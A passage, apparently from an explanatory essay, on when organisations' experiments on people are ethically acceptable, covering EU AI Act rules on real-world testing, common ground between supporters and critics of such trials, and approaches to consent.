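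The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Articles 60 and 61. The amendment of July 2026 delayed the obligations on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's summary, but that delay doesn't appear to cover these two articles, so developers should assume that the consent rules already apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also changed the provisions on real-world testing, so a developer planning a trial needs the amended text.

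### Terms that both sides could accept

Supporters and critics of experiments agree more than they appear to. Dietvorst and colleagues think an organisation can make an objectionable experiment acceptable by leaving out the objectionable policies. Meyer and colleagues defend only trials in which neither option is objectionable or clearly better. Both positions would rule out randomly denying patients care they are entitled to, but would allow an insurer to compare two clear, honest denial letters.

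Critics would add further conditions. The organisation should first use audits and existing variation, and experiment only on what those can't answer. It should choose an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as their health or their debts, and decide in advance what results would make it stop. Someone who doesn't profit from the result should approve the plan and monitor how the risks are spread across groups. The organisation should compensate people for any harm it causes, for example by cancelling the debt from a trial loan that went wrong. It should also commit to publishing the results and acting on them. These conditions are compatible with the case for testing, which depends on the organisation learning something and using it.

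Consent is harder to agree on. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarising Meyer's work, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking if they would help find out. If a tenth refuse, the result covers only the other nine-tenths, which is usually a tolerable loss. For a trial of two reminder letters, critics might accept a public notice and an easy way to opt out. If a trial could cost someone a treatment, a job or a large sum of money, the organisation should ask each person first, and anyone who refuses should get the decision they would have got without the trial.
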